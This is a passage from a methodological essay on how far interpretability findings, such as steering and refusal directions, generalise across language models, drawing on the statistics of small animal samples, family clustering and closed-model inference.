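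Neurophysiologists have the same problem, because many of their studies use only two monkeys. Fries and Maris (2021), in *What to do if N is two?*, made a similar calculation that also allows for false positives. If a share $\gamma$ of the population has the effect, and a test with a false-positive rate of $\alpha$ never misses a real effect, the chance that all $k$ tests are significant is $[\alpha(1-\gamma)+\gamma]^k$. Setting this to 0.05 gives a lower limit on the share that has the effect:

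$$\gamma_{\min} = \frac{0.05^{1/k}-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

| Models tested, all with the effect | Share that may lack it | Share that has it, allowing 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 95% | at least 0% |
| 2 | up to 78% | at least 18% |
| 3 | up to 63% | at least 34% |
| 5 | up to 45% | at least 53% |
| 11 | up to 24% | at least 75% |
| 59 | just under 5% | at least 95% |

Fries and Maris propose one half as the lowest share of a population worth establishing as having an effect, which takes five animals. Researchers studying a language model can run many more prompts and use a much stricter test, but with only two models this raises the lower limit on that share from 18 per cent to about 22 per cent at most.

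A single exception greatly weakens the conclusion a small sample can support. In *Would you agree if N is three?*, a follow-up with Fries and Maris, Psarou, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2025) calculate that finding an effect in two of three animals supports concluding only that at least 9 per cent of animals show it. They were responding to a proposal to test three animals and accept the majority result as typical. That rule gives the wrong answer less than 5 per cent of the time only if at least 87 per cent of animals share the typical result. An interpretability paper that reports success in "two of three families" has the same weakness.

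A larger sample can still be informative when a result fails in one or two models. In the experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, the model's own refusal direction worked in ten of 11 models, and the correctness direction worked on science questions in nine. If the 11 models were random draws from a larger group, the directions would work in at least 64 and 53 per cent of that group, respectively, compared with at least 76 per cent for a direction that worked in all 11. These figures don't include the allowance for false positives.

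These are the shares of models that would pass the test as the researcher ran it. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) make this point about human participants in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, because some participants may have an effect too small for the experiment to detect. Similarly, a model whose direction works only at an untested depth would count as lacking the effect.

### The average effect in two models

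A researcher may want to know the size of the effect rather than how many models have it. Suppose steering moves M's answers by 30 percentage points and N's by 20. The mean is 25, the standard deviation is 7.1, and the standard error is 5. With only two values, a 95 per cent interval for the mean extends 12.7 standard errors to each side, from −39 to 89. It is this wide because two models give almost no information about how much models vary. A third model at 25 points would narrow it to between 13 and 37.

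For two effects $a$ and $b$, the usual test statistic simplifies to

$$t = \frac{a+b}{|a-b|},$$

and it has to exceed 12.7. If M's effect is 30 points, N's would have to lie between about 26 and 35. An effect of 40 points in N would make the result non-significant, although most people would see it as better news than 30. Fries and Maris give a similar example with the firing rates of neurons. They conclude that testing an average across two animals is mathematically possible but will miss most real effects. A test that uses only the direction of each effect needs at least five animals, or six if the direction wasn't specified in advance.

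Pooling the prompts from both models gives a much narrower interval, but only for the average effect in those two models. Statisticians call an effect fixed when the conclusion is limited to the individuals tested, and random when those individuals stand for a population. If a researcher records 60 neurons in one monkey and 40 in another and runs one test on all 100, the conclusion applies only to the neurons of those two monkeys. Similarly, 10,000 pooled prompts can show that the average effect in M and N is 25 points, give or take one, but not how large the effect would be in a third model.

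The psychologist Herbert H. Clark named the mistake in the title of his 1973 paper, *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Psychologists usually made it by failing to treat the words in their experiments as a sample. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate it with two possible titles for an imaginary brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, but the usual statistics support only the first. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed real data, treating the items as a sample, and found that the standard methods had inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200 per cent in most datasets.

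Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found by simulation that false positives can be at least ten times as common as intended. With models, the rate can be even higher. Suppose steering effects vary between models with a standard deviation of 20 points around an average of zero, and a researcher measures one model with a standard error of half a point over prompts. A test over prompts would give a significant result, in one direction or the other, 96 per cent of the time. The effect would be real in that model, but the researcher would be wrong to conclude that models in general have it.

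Testing more models doesn't solve the problem of having too few items. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues with moderate variation between items, treating the items as a sample reduced the standardised effect by 67 per cent with 64 participants and 16 items, but by only 17 per cent with 16 participants and 64 items. Similarly, a researcher who runs 50 models on the same four prompt templates will learn little about whether the results hold for other templates.

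### What a second model adds

Fries and Maris conclude that one animal is enough to prove that an effect exists, but that a useful statement about the population takes at least five. They recommend that journals accept studies of a single animal, because a second one usually adds little and animal welfare is a reason not to use one.

The statistics also apply to language models, but the recommendation doesn't. Testing a second open model takes computing time and some work on the code, and it can change the conclusion in two ways.

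One model can refute a universal claim. If a paper claims that all language models above a certain size have a truth direction, one such model that clearly lacks it would show that the claim is false. Finding a truth direction in every model tested, however many, could not prove the claim with the same certainty.

It also makes it much less likely that the result is a quirk of the first model or of the search that produced it. Ince and colleagues point out that a researcher who keeps analysing pure noise will get a significant result after about 20 attempts on average. Getting one in two participants in the same attempt would take about 400 attempts, and in three about 8,000. This protection depends on applying the same analysis to every participant. If the researcher searches for a layer and a pass mark in N until something works, N adds much less.

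Ince and colleagues give a p-value of 0.0012 for two significant participants out of five. This overstates the evidence, because 0.0012 is the chance of three or more false positives. The chance of two or more is 0.023, so an effect in two models out of five is moderate evidence that at least one of the models has it.

A second model can do a good job of separating an effect that hardly any models share from one that nearly all share, even though the table above makes it look nearly worthless. Suppose the researcher considers it equally likely that the effect in M is a quirk that 5 per cent of models share or a common property that 90 per cent share. If N shows the effect, the probability that it is common rises from 50 to 95 per cent. If N clearly lacks it, the probability falls to about 10 per cent. The second model looks less useful in the table because the table allows every share between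 0 and 100 per cent, and two models can't distinguish a share of 40 per cent from one of 90.

### Where the comparison with animals and people breaks down

All these calculations assume random draws from a defined population. Monkeys belong to a species, and a psychologist can at least describe the people who might have taken part. As Trott points out, nobody has settled what the population is for language models. It could be every existing model, every model someone could train with current methods, or the few that most people use.

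Researchers choose models that they can download, run on their hardware and use with their software. Trott compares this with cognitive science, where samples have long included too many English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. The population of models also changes quickly. Monkeys will be much the same in ten years, but a language model from next year may have a new architecture or a new kind of training, so even a sample that includes every current model is not a random sample of future ones.

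Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, recommend the prevalence method for deep neural networks as well as for people and animals. The method needs a reliable test of each individual, and in this respect it suits networks. A researcher can run a model on any number of prompts, repeat the experiment exactly, and undo every intervention. Errors in the individual results are therefore a smaller problem than in a monkey, if the researcher has found the right layer and intervention strength. The choice of models is the larger problem, and no statistical method can correct it afterwards.

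### Models that resemble one another

Models are also less independent than monkeys or people usually are. Most developers train on text from the web, and much of that text is the same. Nearly all current language models are transformers with similar components. Developers train some models on the outputs of others, which is called distillation, and the new model may pick up habits from the old one. Models of different sizes within a family usually share a training recipe.

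A standard correction treats each family as a cluster. With $n$ models, $m$ in each family, and a correlation of $r$ between the effects in two models of one family, the sample is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent models. For 11 models in five families, the average $m$ is 2.2, and a correlation of 0.5 gives about 7. This version assumes families of equal size. Armstrong and colleagues tested three models each from Llama, Qwen and Gemma and one each from Phi and Mistral. For a plain average over families of unequal size $n_f$, the formula becomes

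$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_f n_f\,\big(1+(n_f-1)r\big)},$$

which gives 121/20, or about 6.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the right value depends on the effect. In Venkatesh's results on indirect objects, every Qwen model relied on a single key-value head and every Pythia model relied on at least two heads, so testing a second size of Qwen added little information. In Ma and Rui's work on couplets, patching the line break worked in the largest Gemma-3 model but not in the smaller ones, so testing another size from the same family was very informative. A researcher who doesn't know $r$ in advance should test models from several families. At a correlation of 0.5, six models from six families are equivalent to six independent models, six models split evenly between two families are equivalent to three, and six sizes from one family are equivalent to fewer than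 two.

Similarity between families can matter too, depending on which models the conclusion is meant to cover. If it covers only models trained mainly on web text, the shared web text needs no correction because it is part of what defines that population. If the conclusion is also meant to cover models trained in other ways, all the tested models share something that those others lack. Suppose this gives models from different families a correlation of 0.2. The 11 models then count as about three independent ones, and even models from an unlimited number of families would count as no more than five.

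The effective number of models can be used in the formula for the share of models that lack an effect. The result is only a rough guide, because the correction was made for averages. If all 11 models show the effect, the upper limit on that share is 24 per cent if the models are independent, 39 per cent if they count as six independent models, and 63 per cent if they count as three.

Comparisons between pairs of models have a further kind of dependence, because the pairs share models. Eleven models give 110 ordered pairs, but each model takes part in 20 of them. A model that responds poorly to steering lowers the result in all ten pairs where it is the receiver. Armstrong and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling models rather than pairs, which made the intervals two to three times wider. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so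 their 110 pairs carried about as much information as 12 to 28 independent ones. They didn't resample whole families, so these intervals don't account for any similarity between models in the same family.

### Predicting a model that nobody has tested

A researcher often cares less about the share of models with an effect than about one particular model. Suppose the researcher starts out regarding every share $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then finds the effect in all $k$ tested models. The chance that the next model drawn from the same population also has it is

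$$\frac{\int_0^1 \gamma^{k+1}\,d\gamma}{\int_0^1 \gamma^{k}\,d\gamma} = \frac{k+1}{k+2}.$$

The chance is 67 per cent after one model, 75 after two, 80 after three and 92 after 11. Under these assumptions, the first success raises the chance from 50 to 67 per cent, so Armstrong and colleagues go too far when they write in their introduction that a finding about one model "provides no evidence about any other" if researchers rebuild each tool from scratch. The first increase is larger than the next two combined, but that comes from the starting assumption and not from any data.

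A different starting assumption gives different figures, and there are sometimes good reasons to choose a particular one. Trott suggests two reasons why induction heads seem to occur so widely. Their function concerns the tokens that the model processes, whereas many other proposed mechanisms start from human concepts, and continuing a repeated sequence directly helps to predict the next token. A mechanism with these features deserves a higher starting probability in an untested model than a direction for, say, politeness. Similarly, the toy model by Ravfogel and colleagues learned to separate true from false statements because doing so improved its predictions. Unlike a count of successes, an argument of this kind can apply to models that differ from all those in the sample.

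The untested model is often larger than all the tested ones, in which case it isn't a random draw from the same population. A trend across several sizes helps if the new model belongs to the same family. Applying the trend to another family assumes that both change with size in the same way. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) examines this assumption for prediction error, using a mathematical model where a task is a list of many components of unequal value. A system may skip a valuable component early in the list and still learn many later ones. In one example, systems whose first unlearned component moves down the list at the same rate can reduce their error in proportion to $N^{-0.15}$ or to $N^{-0.40}$, where $N$ is the number of components learned. Doubling $N$ would remove 10 per cent of the remaining error in one system and 24 per cent in the other.

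This result is theoretical and concerns error, so it doesn't show that steering effects or circuits behave the same way. Wang also discusses a real comparison in which a model that runs its middle layers twice improved faster with added computing power than a model without the loop. The models also differed in width, attention and the number of expert subnetworks, and Wang credits the improvement to the whole combination. Comparing one model from each of two families likewise doesn't by itself show which of their differences caused a result.

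### When the described model is closed

Many widely used commercial models are closed, meaning that outsiders can send them text and read the replies but can't measure or change their activations. A researcher who wants to explain the behaviour of a closed model therefore often studies an open one that behaves similarly. The argument has four parts:

1. The closed model shows the behaviour.
2. The open model shows it too.
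3. A particular mechanism causes it in the open model.
4. The same mechanism causes it in the closed model.

Experiments can establish the first three, but the fourth has to be inferred. That inference is weaker when more of the other possible mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

The original experiments on introspective report injected concepts into Claude Opus 4.1, whose activations outsiders can't access. Singh and colleagues tested two open models and showed that a model can produce the same pattern of results without being able to tell an injected thought from an odd prompt, so the pattern in Claude isn't sufficient evidence of introspection. One open model would have been enough to show this. But Claude's reports may have a different cause from those of the open models, and only someone with access to Claude's activations could repeat the experiment on Claude.

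An inference in the other direction, from a mechanism in the open model to the same mechanism in the closed one, is much weaker. Suppose a closed model writes good rhyming couplets. A researcher who used Gemma-3-27B as the stand-in would conclude that the closed model stores its rhyme at the line break, because patching that position changed Gemma's rhyme in Ma and Rui's experiments. A researcher who used Llama-3.1-70B would conclude that it does not. Neither could tell from the couplets which stand-in matched the closed model.

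The inference is stronger if the mechanism predicts unusual behaviour that the researcher can check without seeing the model's internals. Suppose an open model judges whether a statement is true by whether its words belong together. It should make errors on statements with a "not" in them, and the researcher can give the same statements to the closed model. To use invented numbers, if 90 per cent of models with this mechanism make these errors and 15 per cent of other models do, finding the errors raises the probability that the closed model has the mechanism from 50 to 86 per cent. Correct answers on statements without a "not" would hardly change that probability, since nearly every capable model gives them.

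Testing several open models from different families also helps, because the choice of stand-in matters less if the same mechanism causes the behaviour in all of them. But the closed model isn't a random draw from the open ones. It may be larger, its training data are unknown, and a commercial service may add hidden instructions or filters, so that some of the service's behaviour doesn't come from the model. The provider may also replace the model without changing its name, so a paper should give the exact version and the dates of the tests.

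### Wording the conclusion

Readers can't tell from the sentence "Language models represent truth" how many models the researchers tested or how many showed the effect. Psychologists have debated the use of such general wording in their own papers. Callanan argues in a UC Santa Cruz article (2019) that a single study isn't enough for a broad generalisation, and that such language may better suit a review of a whole literature.

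The title of the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, could mean that some interpretability results carry over from one model to another, which the experiments support well, or that interpretability results in general do, for which there is less evidence. The paper covers three tools, all of them directions in the residual stream, and no circuits. These are a sample of interpretability results, just as "chair", "house" and "tree" are a sample of nouns. A narrower title, like the example Westfall and colleagues give, would name refusal, correctness and sentiment directions in 11 open models.

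The example sentences below are for a paper on steering. The results in the first, second and fourth are invented, and the third uses Armstrong and colleagues' results for refusal.

| Evidence | What the researcher can write |
|---|---|
| One model | "In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the truth direction made the model accept 45 per cent of the false statements it had rejected. We tested no other model." |
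| Two families | "The effect appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. We do not know how common it is." |
| Many models | "Adding the model's own refusal direction worked in 10 of 11 open chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The exception was Mistral-7B, which rarely refuses." |
| Open models and a closed one | "The closed model makes the same unusual errors as two open models in which this direction causes them. It may have the same mechanism, but we could not test this." |

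The past tense helps because it ties each result to the models tested. The third sentence gives the count and names the exception, so readers can judge whether the model they care about resembles the ten or the exception. Writing "91 per cent of language models have a refusal direction" would use the same data but treat 11 models that the researchers chose as a random sample of all language models.
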